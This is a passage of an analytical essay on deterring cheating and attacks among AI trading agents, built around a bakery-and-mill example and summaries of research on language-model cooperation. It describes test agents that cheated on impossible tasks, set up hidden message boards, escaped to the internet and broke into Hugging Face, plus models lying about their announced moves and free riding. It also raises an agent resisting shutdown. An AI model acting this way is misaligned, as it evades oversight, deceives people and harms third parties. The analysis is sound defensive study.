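An agent that withdraws from a single mill affects only that mill, but in a shared project it may be unable to withdraw from just one member. Suppose four bakeries share a cold store. Each has 20 points it can contribute, and every point contributed is worth 0.4 points to each bakery, the same return as in Fehr and Gächter's punishment game. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 points.

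| Who contributes | The free rider | The bakery that responds | The other two bakeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| All but the free rider | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| The responding bakery stops too | 36 | 36 | 16 |
| Nobody | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Three contribute and lock the free rider out | 20 | 24 | 24 |

When the responding bakery stops contributing, the free rider and the other two honest bakeries each lose 8 points. The free rider still gets more than the 32 it would get by contributing. It falls below 32 only if at least two of the three honest bakeries stop. If exactly two stop, the free rider gets 28 and the third honest bakery, which is still contributing, gets 8.

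Locking the free rider out of the cold store works better. The three honest bakeries keep 24 points each, and the free rider gets 20, less than it would have got by contributing. The honest bakeries do no harm beyond withholding what they paid for. But this works only when they can exclude the free rider. If they had paid for a campaign to persuade the town to eat more bread, they couldn't have stopped the free rider from selling more loaves.

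An agent that can't identify the culprit may also stop dealing with a whole category of sellers. If the bakery's agent learns that a cheating seller used a certain AI model, and stops buying from every seller whose agent runs on that model, honest firms lose trade because they chose the same software. This also weakens deterrence, for the same reason that punishing the wrong seller does.

### How language models respond to being cheated

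Language models can be exploited even when they could easily protect themselves. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games of ten rounds each, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In every round, each agent planned privately, told the group what it would do, and then acted. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how far it trusted each of them, and it used those ratings in its next plan.

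The clearest exploitation came in the diner's dilemma, where five diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Everyone gets a payoff of 3 if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones, but each diner does better by ordering the expensive meal.

| Group | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Five Llama agents | 2.99 each |
| Five GPT agents | 2.00 each |
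| One Claude agent among four GPT agents | 2.00 each |
| One Llama agent among four GPT agents | Llama 0.82, GPT 2.37 |
| One Llama agent among four Claude agents | Llama 0.02, Claude 2.62 |

The lone Llama agent tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered expensive ones. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. When the Llama agent announced last, it did even worse, with a payoff of 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. It could have guaranteed itself its security payoff of 2 by ordering the expensive meal every time. It could have done this without any disposition to punish, by ignoring announcements from agents that had just broken earlier ones.

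The agents that protected themselves also missed the gains from cooperation. GPT and Claude agents together ordered expensive meals throughout and earned only 2 points, while five Llama agents together earned almost the full 3 because they were willing to cooperate. That same willingness had let others exploit the lone Llama agent. The GPT and Claude agents did stop lying about their orders. In the first round, about nine in ten announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, but by the fourth all of them truthfully announced expensive meals. To hold its own, an agent would have to cooperate with agents that cooperate and protect itself from those that don't.

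Whether an agent keeps its word also depends heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements in 96.7 per cent of cases in the diner's dilemma and 15.3 per cent in a game where the group does only as well as its least hard-working member. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from zero to 61.9 per cent. Where lying was most common, more than 90 per cent of the time the agents had already written in their private plans that they intended to deviate. Payoff gaps between models were much smaller in the other games, at most 0.45 points. Shi and colleagues warn against reading their rates as estimates for deployed systems. Still, a seller's friendly record in one kind of dealing is evidently weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

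Other models have the opposite problem and can't stop retaliating. In earlier experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 switched to defecting for good after the other player defected once. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven openly available models play four games against copies of themselves. Each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another, up to a limit of 500. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when it could see two rounds and 20.6 per cent when it could see 80.

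A 99 per cent chance of another round is far above the threshold of 1/2, so withdrawal should be more than enough to sustain cooperation. Liu and colleagues think a stray defection provokes retaliation, which stays in the visible record for dozens of rounds and keeps provoking more. When they replaced the history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, cooperation recovered substantially, so the record's content mattered as well as its length. Asking the models to reason step by step often made the collapse in cooperation worse.

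Not every combination showed the curse. In ten, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more however many rounds the agents could see, and the agents' reasoning in those runs referred more often to the long term. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of such reasoning from one game, and its cooperation with 80 visible rounds rose in all four games, by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points. Nearly all the training examples had ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate, which would leave it open to exploitation by a partner that isn't its copy.

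The tested models are small by current standards, and a frontier model might forgive more readily. Either way, the bakery can reduce the risk by limiting how its agent uses past records. The bakery needs a complete record of deliveries in case of a dispute, but the agent can base its treatment of a mill on the last few weeks and on whether the mill has made up any shortfall.

A third pattern is closer to deterrence without spite. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro compete for market share or network capacity. The agents cooperated when their instructions explained the benefits. A formula fitted to their behaviour suggests that the weight they gave to others' earnings dropped almost to zero as soon as somebody deviated. It also suggests that their pressure on the deviator grew with the size of the deviation,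 eased when the deviator corrected itself, and stopped in the final round, when pressure could no longer affect anything. An agent that retaliated out of spite would have no reason to stop then. But at least some of the instructions told the agents to punish exploitation, so although this shows that a model can carry out a restrained policy, it doesn't show that a model would choose one.

Some agents hardly retaliate. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) reports on 160 sessions of 15 rounds, played in Portuguese between small open models with invented personalities and a GPT-4.1 mini agent. Both sides cooperated in about 74 per cent of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 per cent. Two of the models cooperated in every round of most sessions, while some sessions with Google's Gemma models looked like grim trigger.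 The GPT-4.1 mini agent seldom cheated, so the two consistently cooperative models may never have been seriously tested.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* explains why such games are weak evidence about real dealings. Models have probably met the prisoner's dilemma many times in their training text, small changes of wording alter their choices, and they may behave differently when they recognise a test. A model may also cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing goals. The foundation suggests measuring separate traits instead, including exploitability, which covers whether an agent protects itself and whether it penalises those who exploit it.

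Testers could tell self-protection from punishment by having a partner cheat the agent and then letting the agent cooperate, defect, or give up a point to harm the partner. An agent that keeps cooperating is exploitable, and one that defects is protecting itself. If the agent chooses harm, the testers can repeat the game and tell it that this is the last round. A punitive agent would still choose harm, while one that punishes only to deter would defect.

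## Where does denial fall short?

An agent that protects itself and never chooses harm can still be worth attacking. A threat of punishment would help against some of the remaining attackers, do little against others, and in one case make the problem worse.

### Cheap repeated attempts

Suppose the bakery's checks stop 19 false invoices in 20, and an invoice that gets through earns the seller's agent £100. An attempt therefore brings in £5 on average, so the agent loses money on average if each attempt costs £10. With the same checks, it makes an average of £3 per attempt if each costs £2. If it keeps trying at that price until an invoice gets through, it will on average make 20 attempts, spend £40 and come out £60 ahead. In 50 attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success.

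In the model of attackers and defenders in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), attacking stops paying once the defender's chance of blocking an attempt exceeds 1 − c/G. For a £100 invoice, that gives:

| Cost of one attempt | Share of attempts the bakery must stop |
|---|---|
| £10 | 90% |
| £2 | 98% |
| 10p | 99.9% |
| 1p | 99.99% |

A language model can write an invoice for pennies, so the bottom rows are the realistic ones.

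The bakery can try to make attempts more expensive. *Security Without Detection* (2025) describes a defence for small connected devices that makes each attempt use up the attacker's computing power, time and bandwidth. It estimates that 10,000 attempts would cost the attacker between $1.10 and $312, depending on the price of computing, and the defender about half a cent. Even the higher figure is only about 3 cents an attempt, which would deter an attacker from pursuing a $100 prize only if fewer than one attempt in about 3,200 succeeded. The method therefore works best for a defence that is already strong. It also fails against an attacker that needs only one attempt, and against states, whose extra attempts cost them almost nothing.

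The 92 per cent figure probably overstates the danger, because it assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. In the hijacking tests described earlier, repeated attempts succeeded less often than that assumption implies. Suppose one buyer's agent in ten has a flaw that each attempt exploits half the time, and the other nine have none. The first attempt still succeeds 5 per cent of the time. But after two failures, a flaw is so unlikely that a third attempt costs £2 and returns only about £1.35 on average. A sensible attacker then moves on to another buyer, as car thieves moved on to older cars.

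Punishment can help here because an attacker that has to keep trying risks being identified each time. If the bakery can identify the sender of one false invoice in 20, a £60 penalty cancels the £3 profit per attempt on average, and over 20 attempts the attacker has a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once. The penalty doesn't help against a seller with a throwaway account. A deposit of about £3.20 on every invoice, which the marketplace returns if the invoice passes the checks, would also remove the profit, without anyone having to identify the seller.

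### Attackers that share what they learn

Attackers do much better when they cooperate. Suppose an agent has to get past three defences, each of which stops 95 attempts in 100. With one try at each, it succeeds about once in 8,000 times. If 100 agents work separately, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If every agent that beats a defence tells the others how, the group gets past all three 98 per cent of the time.

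In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well its models could exploit software, without the full safeguards it uses for customers. It meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another and then a way onto the internet, where they searched for anything that would help them pass the test.

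METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. Before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts or with its own published software.

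Cooperation also made agents willing to lose more. METR found that agents often took part in experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the group. Recruiter agents looked for others with little of their working budget left and pressed them to volunteer. The attacker's calculation described earlier assumes that each attacker weighs its own gains and losses. An agent that has already given up on its own task has almost nothing to lose, so making an attempt more demanding or risky barely affects it.

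The case may overstate how well such groups work. The agents sometimes got in each other's way, and in the period METR examined they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted the agents. Its investigators had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts, and assessing OpenAI's safeguards was outside the scope of their investigation.

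The defenders had several chances to stop the agents. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to the test but decided not to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI removed the agents' access and resumed testing on 7 July, but a day later they had a new message board. OpenAI began shutting the test down only on 19 July, after another alarm.

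OpenAI concluded that nobody should rely on any single control, and that organisations need several independent ones to prevent, detect and limit attacks. Several defences work much better if the defender notices when one fails. In the example with three defences, if the defender repairs each breach before the agents can use it again, an agent has to get past all three in one go, and the chance that any of the hundred succeeds falls back to about 1 per cent.

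Retaliation would have been a poor substitute. The agents had relayed parts of the attack through a machine that another firm's customer was renting, and had stored stolen credentials in a stranger's account. If Hugging Face had struck back at the apparent source, it would probably have hurt one of these bystanders. Instead, it closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the attack to the police. To analyse the attack, it first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. It then used an openly available model on its own computers.

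Agents like these probably would not care about a penalty. The company running them has far more to lose, so threatening it might have more effect.

### Losses too small to be worth stopping

Suppose a mill leaves one sack out of every 200-sack delivery to a bakery. The missing flour is worth £20 and counting the sacks costs the bakery £30, so the bakery is better off not counting. If the mill does this to 400 customers every week, it makes about £416,000 a year.

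The bakery could count one delivery in ten, chosen at random, which would cost an average of £3 a delivery. But if a mill that is caught only has to supply the missing sack, it still makes £18 a delivery on average. To remove that profit, the mill has to lose a further £180 whenever a count catches it. This punishment can deter the mill when denial alone can't, as long as somebody will carry it out. The mill would know that an agent retaliating on its own might spend more than the £20 it was owed. A penalty clause in the supply contract is a more believable threat, because the bakery can deduct the money from its next payment.

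The £180 is also the average amount a mill would have taken since the previous count if it cheated every time. A contract that lets the bakery reclaim that amount would therefore count as denial, because it deters the mill by recovering the bakery's losses. But a mill that miscounted once would pay for shortages that never happened, so the bakery might have to offer a slightly better price to get honest mills to sign.

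Attackers can also profit from many small thefts across agents that run on the same model. Suppose it costs £5,000 to find a way of hijacking a model, and every buyer's bank limits the theft to £500. Robbing one buyer isn't worth the effort, but robbing a thousand would yield up to £500,000. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve authors, finds the same effect in a mathematical model. An AI model becomes a more attractive target as more agents use it, provided the cost of attacking it stays the same. The paper also finds that each firm spends too little on prevention, because some of the benefit goes to other firms.

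### Things an agent can't harden

Denial protects things that the agent or its principal controls. If a rival posts false reviews saying that the bakery's bread made people ill, the bakery can't block them, because they are on somebody else's website. The volunteer who rejected an AI agent's code was in the same position when the agent attacked his reputation.

Denial depends partly on how careful other people are. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found login credentials for 14 of its users exposed on the public internet and used some of them. Denial also can't keep free riders out of some shared projects, such as a campaign to persuade a town to eat more bread.

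Punishment is most useful in these cases. Suppose a false review costs the rival £20 to arrange and brings it £100 of the bakery's trade. The bakery can do little to stop the review from appearing. If the rival expects a one-in-four chance of being caught, a penalty of more than £320 would make the review unprofitable on average. The laboratory games in which students paid to punish free riders also suggest that punishment can sustain a shared project when nobody can be excluded.

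The bakery's agent would still be a bad choice of punisher. If it posted false reviews in return, it might target the wrong rival, and customers would start to ignore honest reviews too. The bakery could instead use a review site that accepts comments only from people who bought something, and pay to extend some of its defences to its suppliers.

### Attackers that want damage

A target's value to an attacker may have little to do with its value to its owner. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patent that cost its owner a million dollars to develop. A competitor that already has factories and customers might value it far more. An owner that bases its security spending on its own valuation may therefore spend too little to protect the patent.

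Cantelli-Forti and colleagues study decoys, which are fake computer systems that intruders waste time exploring. A decoy uses up the attacker's resources, makes it less likely to reach the real target, and lowers its confidence that whatever it took is genuine. A thief who thinks half the recipes in the bakery's files are fakes would value a £100 recipe at only £50. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues expect modest burdens like these to put off opportunists and automated mass attacks. But an attacker with a mission may value the target so highly that no burden a defender can impose will stop it, and decoys then only delay it and give the defender information. The researchers' improvements cut the cost of running a decoy by about 63 per cent compared with one that used a language model for every response, but they haven't yet measured how much attackers spend.

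The bakery could face a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a rival would gain £50,000 if the bakery's order system failed in Christmas week. If each attempt cost £2, the bakery would have to keep the chance of success below one in 25,000 to make an attack unprofitable. The threat of a large fine might deter the rival, because it has a business to lose. It would be much less likely to deter a vandal with no money, and an angry response might encourage a vandal who wants attention.

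Backups and a second supplier still limit the damage when they deter nobody.

### Showing defences without showing how to beat them

Denial deters only attackers that know about it or suspect it. A thief that has never heard of the bakery's spending cap and expects to empty a £10,000 account will still try.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are an extreme example. Within hours of starting to share messages, they had found a way to produce the answers the test asked for. They kept going because they thought the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. It didn't, and according to OpenAI the attack brought no improvement in their scores. These should have been ideal conditions for deterrence, but the agents didn't know the attack would gain them nothing.

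Telling attackers more about defences can also help them. If the bakery announces that a person checks every invoice above £250, attackers can send invoices for £249. A public league table of how easily each model can be hijacked shows attackers which agents to avoid and which to look for. If the bakery says only that it has defences, without explaining them, sellers have little reason to believe they work. Heavy spending isn't convincing evidence either. The United States ran BioWatch, a programme for detecting biological attacks, for many years, and its technology still performed poorly.

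Publicising a defence is easier when it works just as well after everybody knows about it. Sellers gain nothing from learning that a bakery pays only for sacks it has counted, or that it counts one delivery in ten at random, as long as they can't predict which. Checks that rely on a digital signature are also safe to describe, because the attacker still needs the key. A secret threshold or a filter with known gaps is not safe to describe, but an outside tester can vouch for it by publishing the test results without the attacks that worked. Even then, a program that sends the same invoice to a thousand buyers may never read about their defences.

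This problem affects punishment less, because the bakery can announce a fine without helping anyone avoid it. Punishment by hacking is an exception, because an agent that proved it could crash a seller's web shop would also show the seller what to repair.

### Attackers that change method

A defence against one method of attack gives attackers a reason to develop others. As missile defences improved during the Cold War, the superpowers developed missiles with several warheads, along with decoys and warheads that could manoeuvre. Developing new methods of attack is easier with software than with missiles.

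In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) work out when testing and repair can keep up with attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, testers have at least a 5 per cent chance per round of finding each one that still works, and every repair is effective and permanent. After 231 rounds, the chance that every attack has been blocked is at least 99 per cent. These conditions are demanding, because a repair may stop one wording of an attack but not a paraphrase, and later training can undo the repair.

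The result also changes if new attacks keep appearing, for example because the model can read longer documents. Testers will eventually find and block each attack, but at any given moment another may still work, and an attacker that keeps searching needs to find only one.

Majumdar and Chavan then let the defender choose how much to spend on finding weaknesses in advance and how much on repairing them after a break-in, before the attacker decides how hard to search. Faster repair can shorten the time an attacker stays inside without lowering its chance of getting in. This helps deter a thief that needs time, such as one that steals up to £500 a day, but does little against one that copies the bakery's customer list in a minute.

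Better detection may push attackers towards this kind of quick, irreversible harm, as it does in Nagaraj and Lee's model of an attacker with a fixed amount of effort. They conclude that only prevention works against such harm, which means making the dangerous action impossible for the agent. Their conclusion assumes that no review can catch the action in time. Where a bank can hold a payment for a day, that assumption fails and a check is useful again. The bakery can hold payments, but it can't recall a leaked recipe, so its purchasing agent shouldn't have access to the recipes.

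A threat of punishment covers methods that nobody has thought of yet, which no filter can do. A fine for fraud applies whether the seller sends a false invoice or invents a new trick. But an attacker can choose a new method partly because it hides who is responsible, and the threat then deters much less.

### Defences that make others nervous

Strong defences can also make their owner more dangerous. A country with a perfect missile shield could attack others without fearing retaliation, so its neighbours may build more missiles, even if the country built the shield only to be safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

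The same thing can happen between a bakery and a mill. In the repeated game from the previous section, the bakery stays honest because it would otherwise lose the mill's cooperation. But if the bakery has a second honest mill ready that hasn't heard about the cheating, it can cheat the first mill, move to the second and lose nothing. The backup supplier that protects the bakery from extortion also removes the first mill's only means of deterring cheating. A cautious mill may respond by demanding payment in advance, which exposes the bakery to fraud again.

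The proposal for governments to deter one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage has a similar weakness. If one state starts hardening its laboratories against sabotage, its rivals stand to lose that threat and have a reason to act before the hardening is complete.

Some defensive tools are also hard to tell apart from weapons. OpenAI advises organisations to use AI agents to attack their own systems continuously, so that they find weaknesses before anyone else does. An agent that can do this well could probably attack another organisation's systems too, and that organisation may not be able to tell whether it would.

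A threat of punishment makes this problem worse, because a neighbour is most alarming when it can hurt others and can't be hurt itself. The mill has less to fear from a bakery's defences if the bakery's agent has neither the means nor the disposition to attack anyone. The bakery could still cheat, so the mill also needs protection. Escrow, small payments and mutually trusted delivery records protect both parties.

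| Where denial falls short | Would a threat of punishment help? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts are cheap and the attacker can keep trying | Yes, if the attacker has something to lose | Deposits on each attempt; smaller prizes |
| Many attackers share what they learn | Little against the agents; perhaps against whoever runs them | Independent defences; fast detection and repair |
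| Each loss is too small to be worth stopping | Yes, combined with random checks and a penalty agreed in advance | Reclaiming estimated past losses |
| The agent can't harden the target | Yes, if the culprit can be identified, though the agent is a poor choice of punisher | Websites that verify reviewers; helping partners improve their security |
| The attacker wants damage | Only if it has more to lose than the damage is worth to it | Backups, spare suppliers and decoys |
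| Showing a defence helps attackers beat it | Partly; a fine can be public, but a hacking tool can't | Defences that still work when everyone knows about them; outside testing |
| Attackers change method | Partly; a fine covers new methods, but attackers can choose ones that hide them | Continuous testing; keeping irreversible actions out of the agent's reach |
| Strong defences free their owner to attack | No, it makes others more nervous | Protections that cover both sides; agents with no means of attack |

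## If the agents do not punish, who can, and would it deter AI attackers?

A threat of punishment would help against sellers that skim one sack at a time or keep resending false invoices, but the bakery's agent is a poor choice to carry it out. The agent can count sacks, refuse demands, keep records and report cheats, while a court, a marketplace or an agreement that both sides signed beforehand determines whether the seller loses anything more.

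| Who or what imposes the penalty | What the cheat loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Damages or a fine, which the principal pays | Slow; needs a principal it can name and reach |
| Marketplace | Access to all of the marketplace's buyers | The cheat may return under a new name |
| Deposit | Money it has already handed over | Can't exceed the deposit; ties up honest sellers' cash |
| Contract with agreed payments | A payment to the party it cheated | Somebody has to enforce it |
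| Mediator that acts for both sides | The gains from cooperation | Covers only parties that choose to use it |

Exclusion from a marketplace is a bigger threat than losing one customer, and the marketplace can spot patterns that a single buyer would miss. If honest mills miscount one delivery in 50, a bakery that finds a sack missing learns little about its mill. A marketplace that receives reports of shortages in 30 out of 40 random counts at different bakeries can tell that the mill isn't just unlucky. But the marketplace earns commission on sales, so it may hesitate to exclude a big seller. Some researchers would leave the decision to fixed rules. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a proposal by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which one program monitors market signals for collusion and another escalates penalties.

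Deposits avoid the problem of credibility because the holder already has the money. In the earlier example, a £160 penalty removed the profit from a false invoice. If the marketplace holds that much from every seller, even a throwaway account has £160 to lose. At 5 per cent interest, an honest seller gives up £8 a year. If the marketplace wrongly judges one delivery in 500 to be short and takes the deposit each time, an honest seller with 100 deliveries a year loses another £32 a year on average. The marketplace must also decide who gets the forfeited money. If all of it goes to the buyer, a dishonest buyer can profit by reporting shortages that never happened.

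### How contracts and mediators remove the reason to cheat

Suppose the bakery and the mill trade only once, with the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone defector gets 3 points and its victim gets 0. Before trading, they sign a contract that requires a lone defector to give its victim 1.5 points.

| | Mill cooperates | Mill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
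| **Bakery defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does half a point better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperating the better choice, even if the two never trade again. The payment takes back the point the mill gained by cheating, which is denial, and half a point more, which is punishment. The bakery has an ordinary reason to collect the money, so its agent doesn't need a disposition to punish for the threat to be believable.

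A mediator can get the same result without moving any money. It publishes a rule that it will cooperate on behalf of both sides if both let it choose for them, and defect on behalf of one side if only that side does. A mill that joins the bakery in using the mediator gets 2, while a mill that stays out and tries to cheat gets 1, because the mediator defects for the bakery. The mediator has committed to withdrawal in advance, and it needs no power over a party that hasn't chosen to use it.

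### Comparing the arrangements on language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested how well language models cooperate under such arrangements. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, and had every combination of models play four games:

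- **Prisoner's dilemma.** This has the same payoffs as the bakery and the mill.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both get that amount. If not, both get the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, which drags the price down to $2.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate, but an investor whose partner keeps everything gets 0 while the partner gets 20.
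- **Public goods game.** Three players each choose whether to contribute to a common pot. Each contribution costs the contributor 1 and returns 0.5 to everyone.

With repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. For mediation and contracts, every model drafted a proposal, the players voted, and each player could then choose whether to use the winning one.

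The scores below are scaled so that, in all four games, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more made up a growing share of the population over 1,000 steps.

| Arrangement | Average welfare, equal mix of models | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
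| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement to support cooperation, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly all the time, whether or not it reasoned step by step. Contracts recovered most of what the models lost by defecting. Selection then made results slightly worse where there was no arrangement, because it weeded out the more cooperative models, but it favoured cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts. GPT-4o did badly under mediation. It often failed to use the winning mediator, and sometimes it recognised the best move but chose at random to stay unpredictable.

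The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times, and their margins of error for repetition (0.14) and mediation (0.08) overlap. The gap between contracts and no arrangement is far too large for this uncertainty to matter.

All of these arrangements depend on conditional penalties. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can each sustain full cooperation among players who care only about their own points. Their proofs use a version of grim trigger. Under repetition and reputation, cooperation requires that further rounds be likely enough. However, if everyone expects everyone else to defect, defecting is still an equilibrium under any of these arrangements.

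Reputation led the models to punish defection but not to reward cooperation. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A player therefore had little to gain from behaving well. Lonergan warned of a similar problem with military threats made without reassurance. Human players seem to handle reputation better. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that people give more when kindness is returned through third parties than when it is returned directly.

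Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. The bakery's agent could likewise sign contracts that prevent cheating but give most of the profit to the mill, so a person should probably approve the terms.

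The other risk is to people outside the contract. Two mills could make an enforceable agreement never to sell below £560, with a payment due from whichever one breaks it. They would be cooperating at the expense of every bakery in town. Tewolde and colleagues themselves warn about this kind of collusion.

In these experiments, the agreed payments always went through and every player saw exactly what the others had done, so the results show how models behave once a reliable enforcer exists. The models were also instructed to maximise their points, so they had a reason to avoid losing them. A real seller's agent may have no reason to avoid a fine.

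### Does an AI attacker care about penalties?

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual penalties would work on AI agents. He is writing about how principals can control their own agents, but his argument applies equally to somebody else's. The law traditionally controls human agents through dismissal, fines, imprisonment and damage to their reputations. AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, and they may be insensitive to stigma. Shutting an agent down may be expensive if a business relies on it, and a capable agent might resist. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that a legal penalty can deter a robot only if somebody has built the cost of that penalty into its algorithm.

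Whether a fine deters a seller's agent therefore depends largely on its instructions. An agent told to maximise profit after fines will count them, as the models in *CoopEval* counted points. An agent told to close as many sales as possible may ignore a £160 penalty, because nobody told it to protect the account that pays. Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents come from incompetence rather than bad motives. No penalty will stop an agent from sending an invoice that it doesn't know is wrong.

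Developers can instruct an agent to weigh the risk of being caught. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) built simulated drivers and pedestrians that score the risk of breaking a traffic rule partly by how near the closest officer is. The agents deferred to officers, but their prompts told them to treat a nearby officer as a higher risk. The result therefore doesn't show that a fine would deter an agent without such instructions.

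Experiments with sanctions come closer to answering the question. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had language models play a public goods game and choose between two institutions, one that punished free riders and one that didn't. According to Yehia and colleagues, models trained to reason systematically chose the institution without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o joined the one with sanctions and cooperated. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* reports that conventional models in the experiment contributed at rates of 69 to 94 per cent, compared with 27 to 63 per cent for OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, which reasoned explicitly towards free riding.

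In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, cited in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), people did the opposite and voluntarily moved to institutions that could sanction them. The reasoning models' choice doesn't suggest indifference to penalties, because indifferent models would have had no reason to avoid them. The models may also have wanted to avoid paying to punish others. Either way, a marketplace that demands deposits might lose its dishonest sellers to one that doesn't, which would protect the first marketplace's buyers and leave the second's worse off.

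A later study, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), found no benefit from punishment. It used the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had run in 16 cities, in which players could pay to punish one another. In human groups, this option raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. In groups of Qwen 2.5 models, it lowered them at all six model sizes, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

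At three of the six model sizes, the models that contributed more received more punishment. This looks like the antisocial punishment that was common in Athens and Muscat. But Teo found no sign that it was revenge, because the punishment a model received in one round had almost no relation to what it handed out in the next. The largest model punished low contributors instead. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

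These results may reflect the particular models more than the effects of punishment. The models mostly contributed the same amount each round, whatever the others did, whereas human contributions normally fall over time. A player that hardly reacts to earlier rounds is unlikely to react to a fine. The models were also small and all from one family. Teo counted any unreadable answer as a decision not to punish, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher. He calls the finding about who was punished a secondary observation that needs replication.

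In both experiments the players did the punishing, and Teo's results are a reason to have someone else do it. For example, a marketplace that checks deliveries against a scan wouldn't fine a seller for being unusually generous.

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, tested how much damage one bad agent can do. Four agents shared a resource such as a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and the researchers told one of them to misbehave in one of six ways: taking too much, lying, making threats, punishing, grabbing first, or hoarding out of panic. When all four agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini and cooperated, the resource lasted all 12 rounds. With one bad agent, it lasted 5.2 rounds on average. Weaker models often failed even without a bad agent. Four cooperative agents running on Llama 3.3 70B made the resource last all 12 rounds in only one run out of five.

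The punishing agent did the least damage of the six. Kulshreshtha and colleagues explain that it acted only when another agent overused the resource, which the other three had no instructions to do. Their experiment shows how a punitive agent affects a group that mostly behaves well, but it doesn't test whether the prospect of punishment would have restrained the greedy agent. It does show that the greedy agent needs some restraint, because the three honest agents couldn't save the fishery by being careful.

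### Giving agents something to lose

If AI agents don't care about penalties, developers could try to make them care. They could give an agent its own account, from which fines are deducted, or a strong interest in staying in operation. Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have interests that conflict with its principal's, which is the problem that penalties for human agents are meant to solve. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

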